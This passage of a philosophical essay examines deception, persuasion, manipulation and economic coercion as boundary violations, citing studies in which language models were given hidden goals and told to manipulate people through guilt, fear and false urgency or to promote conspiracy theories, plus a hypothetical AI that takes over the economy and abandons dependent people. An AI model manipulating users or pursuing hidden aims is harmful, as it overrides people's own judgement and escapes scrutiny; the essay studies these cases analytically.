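On the view that a violation overrides a person's own decisions, Sam's deception is again not a violation by Critch's decision rule alone. If the view also requires informed consent, Sam has violated Luca's boundary, because Luca agreed to buy a house with approved foundations and got a different one. Accuracy helps here by showing that Luca was misinformed, but it doesn't show that the misinformation was important enough to undo his consent. A lie about the previous owner's favourite colour, for example, would also misinform him but wouldn't undo his consent.

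The fraud hardly counts under the view based on persistence. If Luca is well off and the house stays up, he will probably live as long as he would have otherwise. If the loss leaves him unable to afford heating or medicine, his viability falls. The same lie would then be a violation against a poor buyer but not a rich one, even though Sam has cheated both.

A view with explicit norms can forbid sellers to lie about serious defects. The harm measure that Richens and his co-authors proposed can also measure the lie's harm in money, once someone chooses the default. If the default is telling the truth, Luca would have paid £220,000, so the lie cost him £72,000. If the default is silence, his credence would have stayed at 50% and he would have paid £260,000, so the lie cost him £32,000. The first default matches Sobel's comparison with the best available message, and the second matches Fallis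 and Lewis's comparison with what the hearer believed before. The £40,000 difference is what a duty to volunteer bad news would be worth to Luca, and legal systems differ on whether home sellers have that duty.

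## Second test: persuasion and manipulation

Sam cheated Luca by telling him something false. But a persuader who chooses which facts to look for can get much of what a liar would, even while reporting only the truth.

### The prosecutor's truthful test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and freeing a guilty one equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full result. The judge knows how he designed it and why.

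With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because innocence is more likely than guilt. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can double that by designing a test that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent, so 60 get a "guilty" result and half of those are innocent. The judge correctly concludes that a defendant with this result is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the odds are even, as the prosecutor wants. A slightly stricter test would give her a positive reason to convict, and he would lose very few convictions.

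For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Investigation | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people freed | Judge is right | Bits about guilt | Bits from report to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Prosecutor's test | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Full disclosure | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Full disclosure gives the judge about three times as many bits of information about guilt as the prosecutor's test does. Someone who tried to protect the judge by limiting the flow of information would therefore choose the prosecutor's test over full disclosure.

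The last column shows sanctioned flow, the information that passes from what the judge hears to what she does. It is slightly higher under the prosecutor's test than under full disclosure, but only because of the share of guilty defendants in this example. If 40% were guilty, a similar test would lead the judge to convict 80% of defendants, and sanctioned flow would be 0.72 bits, compared with 0.97 under full disclosure.

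Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the prosecutor's manipulation either. His test lowers the judge's expected surprise at the truth from 0.88 bits to 0.60, so it isn't deception under Mariven's criterion. The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the test, but the test changes who her mistakes affect. Of every 100 defendants, 30 guilty people go free without it, and 30 innocent people go to prison with it. No measure of what reaches the judge includes the effects on these people.

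A judge with different values would limit the prosecutor to fewer convictions. Suppose she thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one. She then convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, so the prosecutor can get at most 33 convictions in 100 cases, three of them of innocent people.

### When free information can't hurt

The prosecutor's test leaves the judge no worse off by her own standard, because a rational person can't expect to lose by getting free information before making a decision. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967.

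Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof by comparing two tax policies. A government that wants the highest total income could apply one tax system to the whole country, or it could pick the best system for each state. The second policy can't do worse, because every state does at least as well as it would have under the national system. In the same way, someone who learns first can choose the best act for each thing she might learn, and she can always fall back on the act she would have chosen anyway. In symbols:

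Σ p(E) × max EU(a | E) ≥ max EU(a)

E is something she might learn, p(E) is its probability, and EU(a) is the expected value of act a. The left side picks the best act separately for each E, and the right side picks one act for all of them.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates this with a race between two evenly matched horses. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so without more information each bet loses 50 cents on average and it is best not to bet. But one horse has a three-in-four chance of winning if it rains, and the other has the same chance if it is sunny. Someone who hears an accurate weather forecast can bet on the right horse and expect to gain 25 cents.

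The gain is zero if one act is at least as good as the others whatever the person learns. This is true for the judge because acquitting is as good as convicting even after a "guilty" result. By her own standard, she could have ignored the test.

A persuader can do harm where the theorem's assumptions fail, including the assumption that the hearer is certain she will respond correctly to what she learns. Neth imagines a charming stranger at the racetrack who offers an opinion on the horses. Suppose the opinion is worthless, but Ana thinks there is one chance in ten that he will talk her into a bet. Listening then costs her 5 cents on average. Neth concludes that a rational person may have to refuse free information, even if she would in fact have responded to it perfectly.

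Ahmed and Salow describe a failure that involves no persuader. An unmarked clock has a single hand that points to one of 60 positions. A quick look tells Ana only that the hand is at one of three neighbouring positions. If it is at 53, she can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she pays 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and she loses. If the hand is at an even position, she buys the opposite bet and also loses. If she had not looked, she would have refused both bets. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers disagree about whether a glance works like this, but they think the possibility is enough to show that Good's theorem isn't obvious.

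Knowledge can also harm the person who has it because of how others react. Suppose Ana's old car is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good one is worth £3,000 to her and £4,000 to a buyer. If neither of them knows which it is, they can agree on a price between £1,500 and £2,000. If the buyer learns that Ana has had the car inspected, he'll suspect that she would sell at that price only if the car were worthless, so the sale falls through. Ana could lose up to £500 this way, even though the inspection was free and accurate.

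### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the judge as knowing that the prosecutor chose his evidence with the "intent of manipulating her action". Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle lists tactics that a hypothetical Irving might use to get Tonya to do one thing rather than another. He could nag her, make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, threaten to sulk, or play on something she fears. There are four competing accounts of what such tactics have in common.

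The first is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Suppose a cinema flashes a picture of a drink too briefly for anyone to notice, which raises a viewer's chance of buying one from 30% to 50% without changing any reason she considers. We can write this as a flow:

I( decision ; influencer's choice | reasons the person considers )

If the cinema shows the picture at half its films, chosen at random, the flow is about 0.03 bits. The formula resembles the one for infiltration, with the person's reasons in place of her perception side. But the picture enters through her eyes, so infiltration in Critch's sense is zero.

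This measure would catch some advertising that davidad conceded his definition misses. It would also catch a shout that makes someone duck in time to avoid a branch, because the shout bypasses reason even though it is welcome.

Other manipulation works through the target's reasoning. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes Jones, a politician who uses biblical references so that religious conservatives will think he is like them and vote for him. Jones needs these voters to reason that the apparent similarity is a reason to support him, and given their values, it looks like one. Once an observer knows the reasons the voters considered, Jones's choice of words doesn't help predict their votes, so the flow is zero.

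Some philosophers go further and argue that you can manipulate someone even when you give them accurate, relevant reasons for a conclusion you believe. Suppose Ana wants Luca to quit smoking for the sake of his health, which he never thinks about. She talks only about what cigarettes cost, because she knows he is short of money. Everything she tells him is true, and he might thank her, but he might also feel that she was trying to manage him rather than talk with him.

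In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. He distinguishes changing a person's circumstances, which he compares to herding cattle, from acting on the person, which he compares to riding a horse. Only the second is manipulation in his sense. On his account, there are norms for what to believe, want and feel, and a manipulator tries to make someone depart from those norms as the manipulator sees them.

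Suppose Irving describes the dangers of motorcycling to frighten Tonya out of buying a motorcycle. He is manipulating her if he thinks her new fear is exaggerated, and warning her if he thinks it fits the danger. His words, tone and effect on Tonya could be the same in both cases. A measurement at her boundary then can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in what Irving thinks.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account of manipulation the most influential and says it avoids the counterexamples that defeated its rivals, but still rejects it. One difficulty is that a sincere fanatic can manipulate people by terrifying them with dangers he believes in, without tricking anyone.

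Irving's threat to sulk doesn't fit the trickery account well either, since Tonya may be right to believe him. The third account treats such tactics as pressure that falls short of coercion, so it needs a way to distinguish them from ordinary honesty about feelings. A sister who tells Tonya she will be sad if Tonya moves abroad also makes one option less appealing, and may influence the choice more than Irving does. Most people would call only Irving's threat emotional blackmail, because they are judging what he has a right to ask of her and how he uses the friendship to get it.

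On the fourth account, manipulation is hidden influence. Helen Nissenbaum, who also developed the theory of contextual integrity, defends a version of this account for digital technology with Daniel Susser and Beate Roessler. They argue that a manipulator covertly exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions, and so interferes with the person's ability to govern their own life. This covers a shopping app that learns when a customer is tired and shows them offers then, but not nagging, because nagging is obvious to the person being nagged.

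The prosecutor is not clearly at fault under any of the four accounts. He relies on the judge's reasoning, doesn't pressure her, hides nothing, and doesn't lead her to believe anything he thinks is unjustified. If something is wrong with his test, it is what happens to the innocent defendants, and perhaps also that he neglects a prosecutor's duty to seek justice.

### Changing what someone wants

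Neth's version of Good's theorem assumes that learning doesn't change what a person wants. It doesn't apply when a persuader changes those wants, because there is then no single standard for judging whether the hearer gained.

Critch found no rule for when such changes are legitimate, but he sees openness to them as useful. Two people who want the same things find it easier to cooperate, and he suspects that societies hold together partly because preferences and moral judgments "slosh around" between neighbours with little control. He also relates this openness to the question of when an AI system should let people change it.

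A person's approval afterwards isn't enough to make a change legitimate. A cult's new member may approve warmly because the cult has also changed the standard by which he judges. Requiring approval beforehand is too strict. A teenager who finds opera boring may have no wish to love it, but a teacher who wins him over does him no wrong. Counting bits wouldn't distinguish the teacher from the cult, since both could convey the same number.

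This kind of influence is often unintended. In a discussion with Critch, a reader suggested that people mostly get the topics they think about from their neighbours. A group that enjoys discussing the evidence for an idea, and rarely mentions the evidence against it, will end up too confident. Suppose there are five facts on each side, independent and equally strong, and each one doubles or halves the odds. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all ten stays at 50%. Someone who hears only the five in favour, and doesn't allow for the selection, reaches 97%, even though every fact is true and nobody tried to mislead them.

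### Experiments that separate tactics from results

Psychologists and AI researchers have tested how AI systems influence people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the systems were more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. "Process harm" is the attempt to get round a person's reasoning, which the paper counts as a harm even if the attempt fails. "Outcome harm" occurs if the attempt works and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

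The nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investments and health supplements. A third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with half of these people. With the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. Participants rated their beliefs before and after, and then had chances to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

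The team counted eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet on policy, the two versions of the model did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds or acted. In the investment studies, the manipulative version strengthened the existing leanings of more people, but it was no better at reversing people's views or getting them to stake money. Its advantage was clearer on health, where it reversed more people's views than the other version did.

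Success also varied by tactic. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, so the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. The stakes were also low, because the researchers could not ethically cause serious harm.

These results make it hard to identify manipulation by measuring its effect. If two conversations influence a person equally but only one uses guilt and false urgency, we can't tell from the amount of influence which one was manipulative. Counting manipulative tactics doesn't measure how much a conversation influences someone, either. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden harmful aim,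 such as making the person dependent on it, and in others a hidden aim meant to benefit them. The researchers ran several existing manipulation detectors on the transcripts. The change in people's beliefs had almost no correlation with whether a detector found manipulative tactics, or with how truthful it rated the chatbot. Only a general rating of persuasiveness had a significant correlation, and it was weak (0.14).

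*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment that tested whether manipulation depends on being hidden. In it, 488 people talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them used an interface that named the chatbot's tactics in real time and explained its aim. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim than the beliefs of people without the interface.

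This supports the hidden-influence account, since exposing the influence removed most of its effect. But the interface also told people that their adviser might be manipulating them, which is a reason to distrust any adviser. Every participant had a chatbot with a harmful aim, so the experiment can't show whether similar warnings would make people reject good advice too.

### The same method for true and false beliefs

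More information can make a message more persuasive without making it more accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The researchers then compared these people's opinions with those of a control group.

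The study tested eight styles of argument, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction, to give plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

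The researchers then checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but the share fell as models became more persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. After they controlled for the total number of claims, the number of false ones had no detectable effect on persuasion. Listeners apparently responded to how much evidence they seemed to be getting, which they couldn't check during the conversation. A large flow of claims therefore indicates strong influence, but the influence would be just as strong if the claims were true.

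In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had used AI conversations to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran the method in both directions. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI system then argued either for the theory or against it, at random. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The table gives the average change in belief in the first three of their four experiments, which involved 2,724 people:

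| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the AI system was on average about as good at misleading people as at correcting them, and the channel and format were nearly the same. But the largest changes came mostly from corrections. With the safeguards removed, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. An alarm set to detect changes that large would have flagged more than twice as large a share of the corrections as of the attempts to mislead.

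The instruction to use only true claims separated the two much better. It cut the misleading effect by nearly two thirds and had no significant effect on the corrections. Part of the reason is that in 15% of the conversations where the model was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. When it did promote the theory, it was still less convincing than before.

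The model could still mislead people. In the conversations where it complied, it kept 64% of its original effect by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A rule that each sentence must be true can't catch this, although Mariven's criterion could. The good results also depend on most of the theories being false. An AI system instructed always to argue against conspiracy theories would mislead people about the few that are true.

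The fourth experiment tested four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. When told to raise participants' belief in a theory, three of them did so by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. Participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while the model that promoted theories most effectively raised that share by only about 9. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe. If so, the harm from a misleading conversation depends partly on what the listener does afterwards.

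### How European law draws the line

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some manipulative systems outright. The ban on manipulative techniques has three parts, and a system breaks it only if all three apply:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
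- **Distorted decision.** The technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or does distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or disability. It too applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm.

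Each part of the main ban resembles one of the views of boundary violation. The first part concerns how the influence reaches the person, the second whether it overrides the person's own decision, and the third whether it causes harm. The law requires all three, which avoids the worst mistakes of each view. The ban doesn't cover an honest chatbot that persuades a man to put his savings into a restaurant that fails, because the chatbot harmed him without using a forbidden technique. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that frightens smokers into quitting with invented statistics either. That chatbot uses a forbidden technique and distorts the smokers' decisions, but it probably does them no significant harm.

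The second example would trouble anyone who thinks people have a right not to be deceived, even for their own good. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the law defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome, while they count the attempt itself as a harm. They also point out that small harms to many individuals can add up to a large harm to society, which a threshold requiring significant harm to each person might miss.

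To apply the wording, regulators and courts must also decide when a technique is "manipulative", which philosophers still dispute, and how much a person has to understand for a decision to be "informed". To judge whether someone would otherwise have decided differently, they must choose what to compare the technique with, such as silence or a balanced account of both sides.

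## Third test: economic pressure

The European ban on manipulation covers only decisions that someone has distorted. But people can also lose a great deal through free, fully informed decisions if someone has already removed their better options.

### Two employers, then one

Suppose Ana is a welder in a remote town where only a shipyard and a railway workshop need welders. Her work is worth £20 an hour to either of them. Without a job at one of them, she could make £9 an hour mending gates at home. The two firms compete for her until her wage reaches £19. Then the shipyard buys the workshop, closes it, and sends Ana an entirely truthful letter offering her £10 an hour. She looks for something better, finds nothing and accepts. If she works 1,800 hours a year, she now earns £16,200 a year less.

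Suppose the takeover had a 50% chance of happening, and the shipyard would have offered £19 without it. The letter then supplies 1 bit of sanctioned flow, because Ana learns from it which wage she will get. Infiltration is zero, because an observer who has seen the letter can't predict her response any better by also knowing about the takeover. Her answer shares zero bits with the takeover, because she would accept either wage. If there had instead been a 50% chance of a second employer arriving and raising her pay from £10 to £19, the letter would also have carried 1 bit.

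The other measures don't detect the harm either. A good model of how people behave predicts that someone with one job offer will probably take it. This fits davidad's verdicts that a bad trade doesn't pierce a boundary and that destroying someone's food sources almost surely doesn't. Ana's choice follows from her own decision rule. She understands the offer, nobody threatens her, and her beliefs are more accurate after she reads the letter. She will probably live about as long on £10 an hour as she would have on £19.

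One could instead measure the options Ana has left. "Empowerment" is the largest number of bits that an agent's choices can send into its own future. Before the takeover, Ana could end up at the shipyard, at the workshop or at home, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Afterwards she has two possibilities, or 1 bit. But empowerment doesn't measure how good the options are, so the loss would be the same if the workshop had paid only £5 and she would never have gone there. The shipyard could also restore the full 1.58 bits by offering her a choice between two sheds, both at £10 an hour.

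### A better product and the only well

People often make others poorer without wronging them. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined someone with a cupboard full of handmade lace to sell. The day before the market, a neighbour invents a machine that makes equally attractive lace for much less. The neighbour never touches the handmade lace, but the lace-maker may be ruined. Thomson thought it plain that the neighbour infringes no right. John Stuart Mill had taken a similar view of everyone who loses a fair competition.

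*Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?* (Endörfer, 2021) examines the usual defence of market harms, which is that the losses come with equal gains. If the price of a bag of apples falls by £1 and people buy 200 bags, the sellers lose £200 and the buyers save £200. A factory that poisons a river is different because it doesn't pay for the damage, and so it produces more than it would if it had to.

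Endörfer replies that this defence would also excuse extortion. Suppose Alice enjoys breaking legs and would pay $50 to break Bob's, while Bob would pay $60 to keep them whole. He gives her $51 to leave him alone. Both prefer this to a broken leg, and the bargain is efficient because no other arrangement would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. If efficiency were enough to rule out interference, the state shouldn't stop Alice. Endörfer concludes that severe harm through prices gives the state a reason to act, just as other harm does, and that efficiency alone can't cancel that reason. Other considerations may still count against banning the lace machine, but the argument makes it harder to say that competition never wrongs anyone.

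In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) judges a person's control over what others need by how they gained it. He adapts John Locke's condition that nobody may take an unowned thing if this leaves others worse off than if it had stayed free to use. Nobody may therefore claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, or get around the rule by claiming one hole and buying the rest. The condition doesn't apply to someone who competes with an existing seller by making a rival product. A researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may also refuse to sell it except on her own terms, because the drug wouldn't exist without her.

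The lace-maker and the thirsty traveller both learn a true fact about prices and respond sensibly, so measurements at their boundaries don't explain why Nozick treats them differently. His explanation depends on a comparison with what they would otherwise have had and on a theory of ownership. Under that theory, the owner of the last water hole can't charge what he likes, even if the others dried up by accident. But Nozick adds that the situation would be different if the owner's hole had survived because of special precautions he took.

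### Threats and offers

In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Nozick argued, roughly, that one person, P, coerces another, Q, if P credibly threatens to make some action worse for Q, and Q avoids the action partly for that reason. But threats and offers can look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

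To tell them apart, Nozick compared the result of refusing with a baseline, which he described as the normal or expected course of events. Someone who refuses the robber ends up worse off than the baseline, and someone who refuses the drug company doesn't. Ana would make £9 an hour if she refused the shipyard, so the verdict on its proposal depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | What it is worth to Ana | The proposal is |
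|---|---|---|
| The workshop has closed and nobody offers her a job | £9 an hour | An offer |
| The workshop is still open | £19 an hour | A threat |
| The shipyard owes her a fair wage, say £15 | £15 an hour | A threat |
| The shipyard owes her nothing | £9 an hour | An offer |

The letter and Ana's response to it are the same in every row.

Nozick saw that "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. His example is a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does an unpleasant task. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat another person. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the slave prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

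Letting preferences set the baseline in every case would go too far. Most people would like free electricity, so a company that cuts off customers who don't pay would be coercing them.

By 1974 Nozick was relying on rights, and he argued that someone who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone who narrowed the choice acted within their rights. Rights also determine where a person's border lies in his account of border crossings. On this view, the shipyard forces Ana's choice only if it had no right to buy the workshop and close it.

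The legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer developed the moral baseline most fully in his 1987 book *Coercion*. On his account, a proposal is coercive if it meets two conditions. First, the person making it proposes to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, which often means violating her rights. Second, the recipient has no reasonable choice except to give in. Suppose a lifeguard demands a large payment before saving a drowning swimmer. The swimmer is better off with the proposal than without it, but the lifeguard has a duty to save her for free, so the proposal is a threat. Ana may have no reasonable alternative to the shipyard, but if she has no right to a job there, Wertheimer's first condition isn't met.

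### Coercion without a moral baseline

David Zimmerman thought we should be able to decide whether employers coerce workers before deciding whether the economic system is just. People argue about coercion because they think it is a reason to object to the system. If they must first decide whether the system is just, they no longer need to know whether it is coercive. In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), Zimmerman therefore tries to define coercion by its effect on freedom, without mentioning rights.

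He accepts that the slave owner makes an offer, but argues that offers can also coerce. An offer coerces if the person making it prevents the recipient from having a feasible alternative that she would strongly prefer to her situation before the offer.

Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and then offers him a terrible job. Now suppose a second factory owner on the island, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same offer first. Zimmerman thinks both exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him. Similarly, someone who secretly buys up all the penicillin and sells it at an outrageous price coerces a patient, while someone who happens to own the only penicillin left after an accident exploits the patient without coercing them.

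By this test, the shipyard coerces Ana, because it closed the workshop that would have paid her £19. If the workshop had burned down by accident, the same letter offering £10 would be exploitation at most. On Zimmerman's account, the difference therefore depends on how Ana lost her options, which no measurement of the letter could reveal.

It is less clear that the account avoids moral judgements. *Coercive Wage Offers*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Zimmerman's paper, reports Lawrence Alexander's objection that factory owners could give all their capital to their workers, who would much prefer that. By keeping it, the owners prevent the workers from having a better alternative, so the account would make nearly every wage offer coercive.

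Zimmerman could answer that keeping one's own money is failing to help, not preventing. He distinguishes the two but leaves hard cases open. When workers in Youngstown, Ohio, tried to buy a steel plant that its owners were closing, they couldn't raise the capital, although a study had found the plan essentially viable. Zimmerman doesn't decide whether the investors prevented the workers' plan or merely didn't help. The shipyard could likewise say that it only declines to let Ana use a building it owns. Calling this prevention requires a view about what owners may do with their buildings.

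In another case, P steals a car that Q needs for work, and offers to return it if Q does an unpleasant task. This is clearly coercive. If Q had stolen the car from P years earlier, and P has only taken it back, Q's options shrink in the same way, but many people would judge the offer differently because the car belongs to P. Zimmerman himself was unsure about this second version, and suggested that we might have to give up some intuitions to keep the theory.

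An older attempt to leave morality out has the opposite problem of being too broad. In 1923 the legal theorist Robert Hale argued that all property is coercive, because the state uses force to keep non-owners out. In *Are Markets Coercive?*, a summary of his May 2026 paper, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski replies that a person's right to their own body also keeps others out, so by Hale's reasoning someone who won't donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. Such a definition can't identify the cases worth objecting to, just as a definition that counts every crossing as a violation can't distinguish teaching from fraud.

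Zwolinski also criticises the view that free exchange is never coercive, because it counts neither competition nor monopoly as coercive and so gives no reason to prefer competition. He proposes to identify coercion by the facts, as Hale did, and then judge how much each instance matters. Coercion in a company town would matter a great deal, and coercion in a competitive market with a decent safety net much less. I think this is the most workable of these positions, and its value judgments are easy to see. Observers who disagree about morality could still agree that Ana has one employer left, but to judge how serious that is, they would need to decide which of her interests are vital.

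### When both sides gain

Ana is still better off with the shipyard's offer than without it. Her work produces £20 an hour, and she could make £9 without the shipyard, so hiring her creates a gain of £11 an hour. At a wage of £19, she gets £10 of this and the shipyard gets £1. At £10, she gets £1 and the shipyard gets £10.

Many people would call the second division exploitation, although both sides gain and both agree. It is hard to explain how hiring Ana at £10 can be worse than ignoring her when she would rather be hired. Measuring harm against a default doesn't solve this problem. If the default is no offer, the shipyard does her no harm and gives her a benefit of £1 an hour. If the default is a fair wage of £15, the shipyard harms her by £5 an hour, but a distant firm that never considers hiring her does her no harm.

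One answer is that dealing with someone creates duties that strangers don't have, including a duty to share the gains fairly. Another is that exploitation is unfair but forbidding it can still be a mistake. If a law set a minimum wage of £15, the shipyard would keep Ana, because her work is worth £20, and she would gain £5 an hour. If her work were worth only £12, the shipyard would let her go, and she would lose £1 an hour. Whether the law helps her therefore depends on facts about the business. Judging whether £10 was unfair requires a standard for dividing gains, which a flow of information doesn't supply.

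### An economy that people no longer run

Roman Leventov, who writes about AI and ethics, imagined an AI that takes over the economy and stops maintaining it once people depend on it. He thought this AI would have done something evil even though it respected everyone's boundaries.

Lakin tentatively replied that a promise gives the other person a piece of oneself, because they plan their future around it. If the AI agreed to support people and then broke the agreement, it would be stealing from them, and stealing violates a boundary.

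This fits some versions of the case. If a city closes its own power station because an AI system has promised electricity for 50 years, the city has given up something valuable in return for the promise. But suppose the AI only sells electricity a month at a time, and one December it doesn't renew. The city freezes even though the AI has kept every agreement. Years of reliable service could be treated as a promise, but most customers have no right to continued supply when a shop closes, so somebody would have to decide when relying on a supplier creates such a right.

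Lakin's reply also treats the theft as starting on the day the AI stops. By then it may be too late to act, because the danger grew over the years as people lost the ability to manage alone.

People could lose their influence without any broken promise or hostile plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that step-by-step AI development could erode human influence over society's main systems and end in an existential catastrophe. Existing trends and incentives could be enough, without a single transformative advance in AI.

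Suppose that every year firms give AI systems a tenth of the work people still do, because the systems are cheaper. After 20 years people do about 12% of the work they did at the start. Each firm makes the same kind of improvement as the neighbour with the lace machine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows this path to a point where people can't afford what they need to survive. It emphasises that no single agent or event causes the outcome, and concludes that much of the protection has to come later, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

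A rule applied to one act at a time would forbid nothing here. Zimmerman discusses a similar problem with wages. If one employer in a competitive market withdrew its offer, workers would face the same choice as before, because the other employers offer the same wage. To see how employers affect workers' options, we have to imagine all such offers gone. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made the related point that each worker may be free to leave the working class, although they can't all do so. Similarly, any one person might keep a well-paid job in an automated economy, even if most people couldn't.

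The prediction is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in two such scenarios, points out that accounts of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs support, because people without wages buy less and may strike, riot or vote for restrictions, any of which could slow the companies that build AI. But a process that stops halfway could still leave many people poor and dependent, and the flow-based definition wouldn't cover that harm either.

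Some critics of markets think something is wrong even when nobody has lost out. Prices and wages move people between occupations without anyone giving them an argument for the change. According to Franklin-Hall (2025), in *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*, the philosopher Waheed Hussain accepted that markets coordinate production efficiently but objected that they bypass people's judgement in this way. Ana could reply that she used her judgement when she compared £10 with £9. But she never judged the pattern of closures and takeovers that left her with those two numbers. Hodgson thinks Hussain's critique would be stronger if it focused less on bypassed judgement and more on the need to justify the powers that markets create. The argument would then be about who should have power over a person's options rather than what happens to her reasoning.

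### Extending the boundary

The obvious fix is to extend a person's boundary beyond the body to include property, livelihood or community. Each extension covers some economic harms and requires deciding what belongs to whom.

Property is the easiest of the three, because the law already defines it in detail. If Ana's boundary includes her savings, her tools and her letter box, theft and arson violate it even if nobody touches her. But including her property doesn't help her against the shipyard, because she never owned the workshop. Someone also has to decide what counts as property. Nozick suggests that a patent should last about as long as others would have needed to make the invention independently, so even on his theory of natural rights, the limits of ownership depend on an estimate. Endörfer notes that when societies choose the rules of their markets, they also choose who can be harmed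 by other people's transactions.

If the boundary included Ana's livelihood, the takeover would be a violation, but so would the lace machine and a customer who learns to cook and stops going to a restaurant, because each of these also destroys a livelihood. To forbid the takeover and allow the rest, the rule would need a standard for which ways of ending someone's income are unfair. Competition law provides one for some mergers, based on judgements about market power and the interests of buyers and workers.

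A boundary around a community would cover harms that no individual boundary includes. When a town's main employer leaves, the school may lose pupils and the clubs may close, even if every resident finds work elsewhere. But members of a community want different things. A young welder who moves to the city weakens the town, and so does a resident who buys from a cheaper shop elsewhere. If the town's boundary forbids these choices, it restricts the people it was meant to protect. If it allows them, someone has to explain why the company may not leave too.

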